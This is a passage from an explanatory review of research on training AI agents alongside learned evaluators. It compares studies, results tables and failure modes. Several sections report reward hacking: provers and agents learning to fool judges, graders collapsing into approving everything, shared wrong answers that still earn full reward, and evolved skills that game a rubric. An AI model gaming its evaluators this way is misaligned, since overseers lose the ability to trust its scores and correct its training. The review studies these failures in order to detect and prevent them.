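Iacob and colleagues tried to correct this by using the old reviewer's acceptances against its successors. After each replacement, the AI-written papers that the displaced reviewer had accepted form an adversarial pool. The search then scores reviewers by

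*Q* = *p*₊/2 + *p*₋/4 + *r*/4,

where *p*₊ is the share of good human papers they accept, *p*₋ is the share of bad human papers they reject, and *r* is the share of the pool they reject. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, as does one that accepts everything, so neither shortcut is attractive.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of those by the co-evolved writers. It had a stricter standard than the competing reviewers, requiring a clear contribution, sound methods and claims supported by evidence. The search had written this standard before it created the pool, so the pool's effect was to change which reviewer won.

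This correction reduced accuracy on human papers. The adversarial reviewer matched 80 of 100 real decisions, compared with 84 for the most accurate co-evolved reviewer and 88 for the reviewer from the fixed search. The fixed search therefore did at least as well as co-evolution on the only measure of reviewing that had trusted answers.

Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how good the AI-written papers were. Accepting them as often as human papers would be fair if they were equally good, but even a 30% acceptance rate would be far too high if they were much worse. The pool doesn't measure their quality, because every paper in it counts as one the reviewer should reject.

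### Proofs, with and without the system's own grader

For proofs, the anchor was a set of human grades for solutions to Olympiad problems. The final test used 20 problems and three automated graders. It also included a hand-designed prover that had reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

| Prover | ProofAutoGrader | Fixed search's grader | Red Queen grader | Mean | Mean without Red Queen |
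|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen | 3.85 | 4.20 | 4.95 | 4.33 | 4.03 |
| Fixed search | 3.55 | 3.65 | 4.00 | 3.73 | 3.60 |
| Hand-built | 4.05 | 4.10 | 4.05 | 4.07 | 4.08 |

Chen and colleagues point out that the co-evolved prover's lead over the hand-built one disappears when its own grader is removed from the panel. That grader gave it 4.95, well above the other two graders' scores, while all three gave the hand-built prover nearly the same score. The co-evolved prover may have learned to produce what its own grader scores highly. The hand-built prover also earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of gradings compared with 48.3% for the co-evolved prover.

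The co-evolved prover still leads the fixed search's prover by 0.43 points without its own grader. This is weak evidence, because each prover's mean grade has a standard error of about 0.4. The co-evolved prover also needed 88.0 million tokens of search to pull ahead. At 37.9 million, it had the same mean grade as the fixed search's prover.

The evidence for the grader itself is better because Iacob and colleagues could test it against human grades. It was more accurate than the existing graders and the grader found by the fixed search, and finding it took a third of the tokens.

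A judge can improve by becoming less strict, as the proof grader did, so the idea of a bar that keeps rising doesn't quite fit. The grader's first major edit added instructions to be conservative and to look for the key steps of each proof. The edit that helped most came later and was meant to stop it from marking down proofs for being brief or for differing from the reference solution. The Polyglot code reviewers also became more careful about finding fault, limiting themselves to defects they could see in the patch.

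### What happens when parts of the system are missing

Iacob and colleagues also turned off individual mechanisms in the paper-writing domain, using Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller model from NVIDIA. They measured the accuracy of the reviewers on the anchor:

| Version | Reviewer accuracy, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% ± 10.3 |
| No adversarial pool | 91.2% ± 7.4 |
| No erasure of old scores | 92.9% ± 10.8 |
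| No replacement of the reviewer | 78.2% ± 4.4 |

The first three intervals overlap almost completely, so the experiment doesn't show that the pool or erasure made reviewers more accurate. The 91.2% figure, for example, comes from only 57 judgments, 52 of them correct. But erasure did affect the search. Without it, a displaced reviewer returned to its seat, and the search kept exploring the same agents.

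The evidence that replacement matters is clearer. Without it, the frozen reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer help the search choose between writers. This directly demonstrates saturation in a learned judge. Reviewers were also more accurate with replacement, but each version was again run only once. Iacob and colleagues add that some replacements won because they fixed reliability problems in the code, not necessarily because they judged papers better.

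### What the theorems guarantee

Proposition 7, one of two theorems about the search's evaluators, covers the ideal case in which the search measures every candidate's accuracy on the whole anchor without error. A challenger must then get more examples right than the current evaluator to replace it, so accuracy on the anchor rises with every replacement.

By the same reasoning, the process must end. If the anchor has *N* equally weighted examples, each replacement gets at least one more of them right, so there can be at most *N* replacements. If the first evaluator gets 60 of 100 right, there can be at most 40. After the last replacement, the agent faces a fixed evaluator for the rest of the search.

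The guarantee covers only those *N* examples. A reviewer that gets one more of them right may not be better at judging new papers, especially after many reviewers have competed on the same set.

Proposition 8, the 2η limit described earlier, allows for inexact measurements, but applying it requires knowing η, the largest measurement error. Iacob and colleagues prove that the best-belief from *n* examples is within 1/√(4(*n* + 3)ε) of the center of the estimate, for ε up to one half. With 100 examples and ε = 0.05, that bound is 22 points. The actual difference is usually much smaller, about 7 points for 80 successes in 100, but the proven bound alone guarantees little for an anchor of this size.

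The adversarial pool can remove the limit of *N* replacements, because each displaced reviewer contributes new papers to judge correctly. But the standard then changes between checkpoints, so the guarantee allows a new evaluator's score on the new standard to be lower than the old evaluator's score on the old one by as much as 2η + δ, where δ is the largest change that the new pool makes to any evaluator's score.

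The pool counts for a quarter of the total score. If swapping one pool for another changes a reviewer's rejection rate by up to 20 points, δ is 5 points, and with η at 2 points the score could fall by 9 points. A reviewer can also gain on the pool while losing on the human papers, since rejecting an extra 20% of the pool offsets a 10-point drop in accuracy on good human papers.

The ideal case didn't hold in the DeepSWE search, which also used an adversarial pool. Its 11 replacements involved only eight different reviewers, so some displaced reviewers must have returned. That is impossible under Proposition 7, where each new evaluator has to beat every previous one on the same examples. Changing pools, noisy estimates or both must have allowed them to return.

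Similar systems also depend on an external reference. *VeriEvolve* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents that use tools, notes that several recent approaches still need one to validate each improved evaluator.

### What longer runs might show

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. Automated panels, not human experts, judged the papers and proofs. The theorems assume that nothing else changes during an epoch, but an update to a commercial model could violate that assumption. The human decisions in the anchor are imperfect, and a biased anchor could mislead the evaluators.

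The searches were also too short to test the hope that gains will compound. The University of Cambridge's news article about the project, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, calls the work preliminary.

Longer searches would be easier to afford if cheap models could do most of the work. In one paper-reviewing experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote the edits while NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra did the reviewing. Performance stayed close to that of GPT-5.5 alone, and the search cost about one-thirteenth as much. Co-author Nic Lane called this "a narrow result", and the team has not established whether it holds for coding or proofs.

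The existing runs give limited and mixed evidence about what a longer search would achieve. The prover gained an advantage only with the longer search. For the paper writer, using five times as many tokens raised acceptance from 155 to 162 of 400 verdicts. On DeepSWE, the best reviewer took over only after the search had produced its winning coder. That reviewer then judged 1,181 patches, but no later coder overtook the winner.

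## Training a model's weights together with its evaluator

Unlike the Red Queen Gödel Machine, some systems use reinforcement learning to change the model's weights and also train the critic, test writer or grader that works with it. Experiments on these systems come closer to showing whether co-evolution can give a model new abilities, but most are small, and few compare a trained evaluator with a frozen one.

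### From scores to weight updates

Most of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the methods described earlier that make a model's above-average attempts at a task more likely. The model writes *G* answers, the evaluator gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, and the training program calculates an advantage for each answer:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*)/(*σ* + *ε*).

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model writes four answers:

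| Evaluator | Rewards | *μ* | *σ* | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.141 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Saturated | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Nearly saturated | 0.90, 0.91, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.007 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

A saturated evaluator produces the zero gradient described earlier, but a nearly saturated one may be worse. Dividing by *σ* gives a lead of 0.01 over the average as much influence as a lead of 0.2, so if the small differences in a judge's scores are only noise, training pushes the model in a random direction at full strength.

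The same formula can train the evaluator. If a critic writes several critiques of one attempt, and something else scores how useful each one was, the formula gives each critique an advantage too.

### Critics that go stale

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, introduced ECHO, which trains an agent together with a critic that advises it. Each round has four stages:

1. The agent attempts a task, such as finding a suitable product in a simulated online shop. The environment's official scoring rules give the attempt a score *s*₀ between 0 and 1.
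2. The critic reads the attempt and its score, and writes eight short critiques.
3. The agent tries again eight times, with a different critique each time. The official rules give each new attempt a score *s*₁.
4. GRPO updates the agent using the new scores, and updates the critic using the improvement that followed each critique.

The critic's reward is ln((1.1 − *s*₀)/(1.1 − *s*₁)), where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the scores before and after its advice. Advice that raises a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while advice that raises it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. This encourages the critic to find the small faults that remain in good attempts.

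To test whether the critic needs to keep learning, Li and colleagues froze it and repeated the training. These are the results for a model with 4 billion weights (4B):

| Training | Online shop | Household tasks | Science experiments | Web research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
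| Co-trained critic | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

On average, an agent with a frozen critic did slightly worse than one with no critic. Most of the drop came from the science experiments, where Li and colleagues suspect that off-target advice misled the agent. A 7B model scored 6.0 points higher with the co-trained critic than with the frozen one.

The paper attributes the gap to the frozen critic, whose feedback becomes outdated as the agent's mistakes change. In the online shop, the agent with the frozen critic did well early on, then improved more slowly until the co-trained version overtook it. The co-trained critic's advice also became more specific. In the shop, the share of its critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13% early in training to 42% late.

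This is good evidence that an adapting critic helps, but it doesn't measure how fast a frozen critic's advice becomes less useful. Li and colleagues measured the value of the co-trained critic's advice by comparing retries with and without it. In the online shop, the advice added 5.7 points early in training and 7.3 points late. The same comparison for the frozen critic would have shown any decay directly.

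The frozen critic also seems to have been the original model, with no training in writing critiques. If so, the 8.3-point gap combines the benefit of training a critic at all with the benefit of continuing to train it. Freezing a critic halfway through training would separate the two benefits.

ECHO took only 11% to 25% more time than GRPO, so extra computation is unlikely to explain most of its advantage. The official scoring rules never changed, so ECHO is evidence that adapting advice to the agent helps, but not that changing the standard of success does.

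### A coder and its test writer

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, which trains one model as both coder and tester. For each programming problem, the model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests. A separate set of trusted tests, supplied with the problem, serves as the ground truth, and a solution's reward is the number of these trusted tests it passes.

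A solution counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests. The reward for a test that the model wrote then depends on how it treats the solutions:

- If every correct solution passes the test, it earns a point for each incorrect solution that fails it.
- If any correct solution fails the test, it loses a point for each incorrect solution that passes it.

Suppose 6 of the 16 solutions are correct. A test earns a reward of 7 if all 6 correct solutions pass it and 7 of the 10 incorrect ones fail it. A trivial test that every solution passes earns 0.

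This reward comes from a theorem about when a model's own tests can pick out its correct solutions. Let *p* be the share of tests that are right, *a* the chance that a wrong solution passes a right test, and *b* the chance that it passes a wrong test. If

*d* = *p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

is positive, then correct solutions will almost always outscore wrong ones once there are enough tests. The number needed for a given guarantee is proportional to 1/*d*². With *a* at 0.4 and *b* at 0.15, raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.8 raises *d* from 0.075 to 0.45, so the model needs one thirty-sixth as many tests.

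Training with CURE raised the accuracy of the tests by 37.8 percentage points and the accuracy of single solutions by 5.3, on average across a 7B and a 14B model. Training also raised the accuracy of the solutions the models chose from 16 candidates using their own tests, by 9.0 points. A 4B reasoning model that was already much better at coding gained only about 1.5 points on single solutions.

Wang and colleagues report that CURE did better than a control in which only the coder was trained. They attribute this to the control model not learning to write accurate tests, so that it gets less from choosing among its own solutions. That benefit comes from having a good tester when the model is in use, rather than from the tester making the coder better during training.

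CURE never uses the model's own tests to score the coder during training. The tester learns from the coder's mistakes, but it can influence the coder only through the weights they share. By Zong and colleagues' strict definition, this is at most a weak form of co-evolution.

In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues used tests from the finished 4B model, instead of trusted tests, to train a 14B coder for 150 steps, where a step is one round of attempts followed by a weight update. The coder improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. This is encouraging for learned evaluators, but the 4B model was no longer being trained, so the result also suggests that a good evaluator doesn't need to keep changing over a run this short.

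### Research reports without an answer key

*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes SCORE, a system in which one model both writes long research reports and grades them. No trusted tests exist for such reports. As the evaluator, the model chooses which qualities to grade, such as the use of evidence, and how much each should count.

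SCORE has no ground truth to check a report's conclusion against. The evaluator earns a higher reward when eight reports written under the same grading criteria reach similarly worded conclusions. For example, if eight reports on whether a city should ban cars from its center all concluded "it depends on local conditions," the evaluator would earn a high reward. Zhu and colleagues describe consistency as a sign of stability, not correctness. When they froze the report writer and trained only the evaluator, it learned to choose superficial criteria that didn't require rigorous citation.

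GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, limits this problem by adjusting the permitted grading criteria every five steps. But GPT-5.2 also gives the final scores, so the final judge is not independent of the training.

The table shows overall scores for an 8B Llama model and a 7B Qwen model, each in two research agents. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

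| Agent and model | Before training | GRPO | DPO | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-deep-research, Llama | 27.0 | 23.4 | 26.1 | 30.1 |
| Open-deep-research, Qwen | 31.9 | 32.7 | 33.9 | 34.4 |
| GPT-researcher, Llama | 28.9 | 17.0 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| GPT-researcher, Qwen | 32.0 | 30.0 | 35.9 | 35.9 |

SCORE beat DPO by 3.9 points in the first row and by about half a point or less in the others. On a second benchmark, it nearly tied with DPO in one setting and led more clearly in the other three. Zhu and colleagues describe the two rival methods only as "standard", so it's hard to know whether those methods used a fair, fixed version of SCORE's evaluator.

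The training was also delicate. With three reports per question the model hardly improved, and with ten it collapsed.

### An adversarial rubric writer

In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison with a fixed evaluator. They trained models to answer medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians wrote a rubric for each question. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a positive or negative number of points.

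Their system adds two small sets of trainable weights to one base model, one for answering questions and one for writing rubrics. For each question it produces four answers and four new rubrics, and a separate, unchanging judge model applies every rubric to every answer. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equal parts:

- how widely its scores for the four answers are spread
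- how much its criteria differ from one another
- how closely it resembles the physicians' rubric
- how much the answers improve, according to the physicians' rubric, when the model revises them using the new one.

The first part makes the rubric writer adversarial, because it has to look for weaknesses that only some answers have. The last two parts tie the rubric writer to the physicians' judgment.

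The fixed-evaluator control trained the same models on the physicians' rubrics alone. The table shows the share of available points that each model earned on 1,000 difficult test questions:

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 25.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics only | 27.8% | 38.3% |
| Co-trained rubric writer | 36.6% | 42.3% |

Co-training therefore added 8.9 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger one. Part of this gain probably came from grading each answer more often, since the co-trained version used four times as many judgments per question. Co-training the 8B model took 60.5 hours instead of 33.9, so the two methods did not use equal compute.

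Ding and colleagues report that a version with a frozen rubric writer did better than training with the physicians' rubrics but worse than the full system. So some of the full system's advantage came from grading with rubrics that the base model wrote, and some from updating the rubric writer. The 4B versions with one or more parts of the reward removed, including the frozen one, scored between 29.1% and 34.5%.

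The rubrics can be badly wrong. One published example, for a question about emergency signs of throat swelling, deducts six points for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care.

Ding and colleagues also trained without the physicians' rubrics. The 4B model still reached 34.0% on the medical test, but it fell below the untrained model on the three other benchmarks. For example, its score for following instructions with several constraints dropped from 47.8% to 34.5%. Without the rubrics to anchor them, the two roles seem to have improved on a narrow kind of question and become worse at others.

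Each experiment ran only once, and the judge model used in training also scored the final test. The trained model had not seen the physicians' rubrics for the test questions, but it could still have learned to exploit the judge's scoring biases.

Related systems differ in which parts they train. *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate project despite its name, also trains the answering model and rubric writer while keeping the grader fixed. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) compares its method with two others. One trains the rubric writer and the judge in turn, using preference labels, and the other switches between answering and rubric writing every 50 steps.

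### One model in every role

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) has one model write problems, solve them and judge the solutions. The problem writer gets a higher reward for problems that the judge rates as well formed and that are difficult for the solver. With a 3B model, the average gain across benchmarks was 4.54%. Because the same model fills all three roles, an error in its knowledge or reasoning could affect all of them.

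It is also hard to tell why such a system improves. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to check their own mathematical answers became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better. So when the solver and evaluator share weights, training the evaluator may help the solver by giving the model more practice, even if the evaluator's scores are no more useful than before.

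*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger 27B model and a different training method. The model writes a plan for dividing a research task among copies of itself, carries it out, compares the result with its previous best, and revises the plan. It then trains to imitate its best attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Two stronger models that were not used in training compared the new model's work with the original's on three held-out tasks. They preferred the new model's work in 53.9% of decisive comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two.

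The model also became a better judge, although it had trained only on attempts at tasks. Its rate of agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% after one cycle, but only to 93% after the second. This suggests that a better agent is also a better judge, and it is more direct evidence than the earlier comparison of models of different sizes.

Better judging may not have mattered much here. When Lee and colleagues varied the parts of the search, they found that the model's ability to write better plans was the limit more often than its ability to judge the results. The gains also didn't extend to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, where the score went from 37.3% to 35.2%, a change small enough to be noise.

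### How large and how long

The gains are difficult to compare because the researchers measured them against different things:

| System | Model size | Compared with | Gain | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | 4B and 7B | A frozen critic | 8.3 and 6.0 points | Not reported |
| CURE | 7B and 14B | The untrained model | 5.3 points on average | 350 steps |
| SCORE | 7B and 8B | DPO | 0.1 to 3.9 points | 50 to 120 steps |
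| EvoRubrics | 4B and 8B | Fixed physicians' rubrics | 8.9 and 3.9 points | 500 steps |
| Multi-Agent Self-Supervision | 27B | The untrained model | 69.9% win rate | 2 cycles |

ECHO and EvoRubrics provide the best evidence because both tested a frozen evaluator. In both, the larger model gained less. If that pattern continued, co-training might add little to the much larger models that leading companies build. But two small models per study are too few to establish a trend, ECHO's two models come from different generations of the Qwen family, and CURE's 14B model gained more than its 7B model.

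The runs are also much smaller than those used for self-play in games. Training the 8B EvoRubrics model took about 480 GPU-hours, not counting the judge, while AlphaZero took 20,000 chip-hours on different hardware. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether the advantage over a fixed evaluator would keep growing.

### What leading laboratories have documented

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a leading AI laboratory based in China, trained a model to write mathematical proofs and a verifier to find faults in them. DeepSeek alternated between improving the verifier and using it to improve the proof writer. A second check tested whether the reported faults were real, which greatly reduced the number of faults that the verifier invented.

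As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek spent more computation on checking each one and used the results as new training labels for the verifier, with no human grading. This can enlarge an anchor, at least in a field where careful checking can settle most disputes. The model performed strongly on competition mathematics, but that result alone doesn't show how much the alternation contributed.

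Alibaba has documented two other ways of changing an evaluator during development. In the first, a reviewing agent helps to update the Qwen Team's shortcut monitor between stretches of training. In the second, described in *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent managed a series of training runs. It studied each run and proposed changes to the rewards, the data and its own diagnostic tools, and people approved each new run.

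For bug fixing, hidden tests decided whether a repair was correct, and the agent added small bonuses for good working habits. At first, searching the code before editing it and running tests afterward each earned 0.1. Many attempts received identical rewards, which gave GRPO little training signal, so the agent raised the bonus for running tests to 0.15. On 77 held-out tasks, the resulting 9B model fixed 38.2% of bugs, compared with 33.8% under the team's best human-designed training setup. The hidden tests never changed, so this is closer to automating a training engineer's work than to evolving the standard of success along with the model.

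Researchers at ByteDance contributed to both CURE and SCORE, and researchers at Alibaba to ECHO, so large companies are interested in these methods. This doesn't show that either company uses them to train its main products. Companies publish few details about how they train their best models, so it is hard to know how common co-training is or how much it improves those models.

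## How agents and evaluators come to share errors

An agent and an evaluator that learn from each other can learn the same mistake. The evaluator then approves the agent's wrong answers and the training score rises, but the agent gets no better at the task. Many co-training systems are vulnerable to this because they use one model, or copies of it, in several roles.

An agent can also fool a judge that never changes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems with frozen language models as judges. In one case, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool. By the end of training, a 1.5B judge accepted nearly all wrong answers and a 7B judge accepted about half.

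Unlike a frozen judge, a judge that learns from the agent's work can acquire new weaknesses. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a co-evolving system whose pass rate on training problems peaked at 69.6% while its score on an outside set of programming problems was falling.

### Sixteen wrong answers with full reward

In the simplest case, the evaluator is agreement. A model answers the same question 16 times, and each answer earns a reward equal to the share of the 16 that match it. Suppose the question is what a short program prints, and the right answer is 12. The advantages below come from the GRPO formula given earlier:

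| Answer | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (wrong) | 9 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 12 (right) | 5 | 0.31 | −0.62 |
| Two other wrong answers | 1 each | 0.06 | −2.04 |

Training makes 10 more likely and 12 less likely. Eventually all 16 attempts give 10, and each earns the full reward of 16/16. Every advantage is then zero, so the model stops learning from this question. A correct answer key wouldn't help at this point, because all 16 attempts would still get the same score.

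*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives a model toward the answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an example in which a 3B model, after 846 training steps, answered "0" to both a question about dissolving sugar and one about a spinning wheel. Its written reasoning contained the right answer each time, but it received full reward for "0" because all its other attempts gave the same answer.

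Majority voting can still work well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains when it can replace verified rewards by looking at whether the errors in a batch of problems have a shared component. If each wrong vote pulls the weights in a different direction, the errors should largely cancel. But a model that answers "0" to everything makes the same error on every problem, so the errors add up.

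A learned grader can fail in a similar way. If a model uses the same weights to write and grade answers, it can raise its reward by writing better answers or by grading more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that ordinary training does not favor better answers over lenient grading, and calls the resulting failure "always-yes collapse".

### A gate on which tasks enter training

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) tested whether a system can prevent this by controlling which problems it trains on. One 4B model served as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it, and the solver makes 16 attempts to predict what the program prints.

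Each role's reward can come from running the program or from the model itself. The solver is rewarded for matching either the program's real output or the answers from its other attempts. The proposer's reward rises as the solver fails more often, with failure judged against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed the program would produce.

A gate separate from the rewards controls which programs enter the training pool. When the gate is on, the system runs each program twice and admits it only if it finishes and gives the same output both times. When the gate is off, the system admits any program it can parse.

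Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations, both in Python and in a much simpler language designed for the experiment. The table shows the final accuracy on held-out problems:

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
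| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |

In Python, every version learned if it had the gate and collapsed if it didn't. The same happened on two other tests, predicting a program's input and writing code.

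With the gate on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding the right answer. The gate only removed problems that had no stable answer, without revealing any program's output to the solver. When a problem has a stable answer, wrong attempts probably differ from one another while correct ones match, so agreement is a reasonable guide to correctness.

Without the gate, the Python runs failed for two reasons. One was that solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer on every attempt. Within about 200 steps, they were earning nearly full reward while getting almost no answers right.

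The proposer began writing programs whose output can change from one run to the next, so solvers rewarded for matching the real output failed. For example, a Python program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time. The recorded "right answer" is then partly random, so no solver can learn to predict it.

The simple language separates the effect of ambiguous programs from the effect of rewarding agreement. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and a program that runs always produces the same single whole number. Because this rules out ambiguous programs, solvers rewarded for matching real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy even without a gate. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, so rewarding agreement can cause a collapse by itself.

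Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The Python results fit this well, but in the simple language an accurate reward was enough to prevent collapse. The gate's benefit in the simple language is also less certain, because the test had only 150 problems. Each score therefore has a standard error of about 4 points, and the gains over the untrained model were 7 to 10 points.

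### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

In Python runs without the gate that rewarded the solver for agreement, the model collapsed in fewer steps with a proposer rewarded on real outputs than with one rewarded on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. One might expect training to be safer when the proposer checks its problems against real outputs.

They attribute this to the better-informed proposer writing cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to converge on a single answer. The solver therefore reaches full agreement sooner, and its reward does not require the shared answer to be right. With the gate on, the same two rewards produced 67% accuracy.

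The paradox is about speed, since both Python runs ended near zero. It also may not generalize, because in the simple language the model with the better-informed proposer finished at 38% and the other at 18%. Still, the result suggests that giving one role access to the truth may not help if the other role's reward doesn't depend on it.

### When the gate leaks

Pu and colleagues then let a share of the bad programs through at random, with neither role's reward using real outputs. When 5% got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out Python problems fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Held-out accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but it was 0.4% when 40% did.

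The collapse took longer to show in a broader average of several tests. At a leak of 40%, this average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%. Someone watching only the average would have concluded that the model wasn't learning much and missed that it had lost the skill it was practicing.

The growing gap in training would have been a good early warning, but measuring it requires the correct answers. Developers who reward agreement usually do so because they don't have those answers.

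In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of bad programs through. At step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under a gate that stayed strict throughout. Oddly, the late leak did much more harm than the same leak from the start, though variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

Running each program twice takes little compute. But even with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were entering the pool late in training, and learning stalled after about 440 steps. A looser gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues think the proposer had run out of new problems of suitable difficulty.

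### Search agents that agree on wrong answers

In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found shared errors in agents that answer questions by searching for evidence. They studied Dr. Zero, a system in which a proposer reads a document and writes a question and an answer. A solver attempts each question five times and trains on the proposer's answers, whether or not those answers are right. The proposer's reward is highest when exactly one attempt matches its answer, falls as more attempts match, and is zero when all or none do.

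Suppose a document gives the opening date of a bridge as 1932, but the proposer misreads it as 1923 and the solver trains on the wrong date. If the proposer later makes the same mistake in another question from that document, the solver may well answer 1923 too. The system counts the match as a success and can reward the proposer for it. Chen and colleagues call this co-cheating, though it involves no intent.

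To measure it, they had GPT-6 Astra audit the training records afterward. For each question, the auditor worked out an answer from the source document, then checked the proposer's answer and the solver's five attempts against it. The audit covered about 86% of the material and did not affect training.

In the first of three rounds, the proposer and solver gave the same wrong answer in less than 0.5% of cases. By the third round, they did so in 6.1% of cases with a 4B model and 8.8% with a 9B model. The 9B solver matched the proposer's answer 75% of the time but was right only 69% of the time.

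Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, multi-sample verification, the model answers each new question six more times, three with the source document and three without. The question enters training only if the majority answer with the document matches the majority answer without it.

CrossFit instead changes which solver scores the questions. It divides the documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. Each extra solver scores only questions from the group it wasn't trained on, so it has never learned from the proposer's mistakes about those documents. The main solver still trains on both groups.

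| Training method | False agreement, 4B and 9B | Search benchmarks, 4B and 9B | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.4%, 40.9% | – |
| Dr. Zero | 6.1%, 8.8% | 40.0%, 42.8% | – |
| Multi-sample verification | 5.7%, 7.2% | 40.7%, 43.6% | About 90% |
| CrossFit | 3.0%, 3.7% | 48.8%, 51.2% | 72%, 79% |
| Both remedies | 2.0%, 1.7% | 49.1%, 51.5% | 161%, 169% |

CrossFit worked much better than asking the same model to check itself, and cost less. It raised benchmark scores by more than 8 points, while false agreement fell by much less. Better training questions probably explain much of the gain, since the proposer's accuracy rose from 75% to 82% with the 4B model and from 74% to 85% with the 9B model.

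The most informative test used the same 3,000 saved questions throughout and varied only the solver that scored them:

| Scoring solver | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Separate, trained on all documents | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Trained on a random half of the questions | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained on different documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

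A second evaluator helps little if it learned from the same faulty answers. Even splitting the questions at random barely helped, because two questions from one document could end up on opposite sides of the split.

CrossFit can't remove errors that predate the experiment. Both extra solvers start from the same pre-trained model, so they may share a false belief that neither learned from the proposer. Related documents can also repeat the same error.

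### A metric anchored to ten examples

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect an evolving evaluator to fail sometimes, so they designed their system to catch those failures. The system, Double Ratchet, evolves an agent's skills together with the metric that scores its work. The metric combines small detectors that each look for a particular kind of flaw.

The search for a good metric favors combinations of detectors that agree with ten reference examples, and it also uses consensus over unlabeled outputs. An anchor held out from the search provides a further check.

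The held-out anchor is important because ten examples are very few for a search of this kind. If each example were a yes-or-no judgment, a random metric would match all ten about once in 1,000 tries, so a search through 1,000 random metrics would probably find one that matched all ten.

On code, database queries and written reports, Double Ratchet kept 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same skill search achieved using correct answers or the best available rubric. This is encouraging for tasks with no ready-made metric. But the evolved metric roughly matched a good fixed one, so the result doesn't show that co-evolution took the agent much further.

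When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards tied to the anchor, the metric collapsed into what they call a "vacuous detector". For instance, a detector that never finds a flaw would give every output the same score. Removing the process that revises and retires detectors did not cause this collapse.

The safeguards, including the anchor, did not stop the agent from evolving skills that gamed the rubric for reports. An independent judge caught the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. After that, a judge that took the task into account preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner.

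### Can a system avoid shared errors without outside truth?

These remedies show that shared errors are often avoidable. It is less clear whether a system can avoid them when it has no outside source of truth, as in many open-ended tasks.

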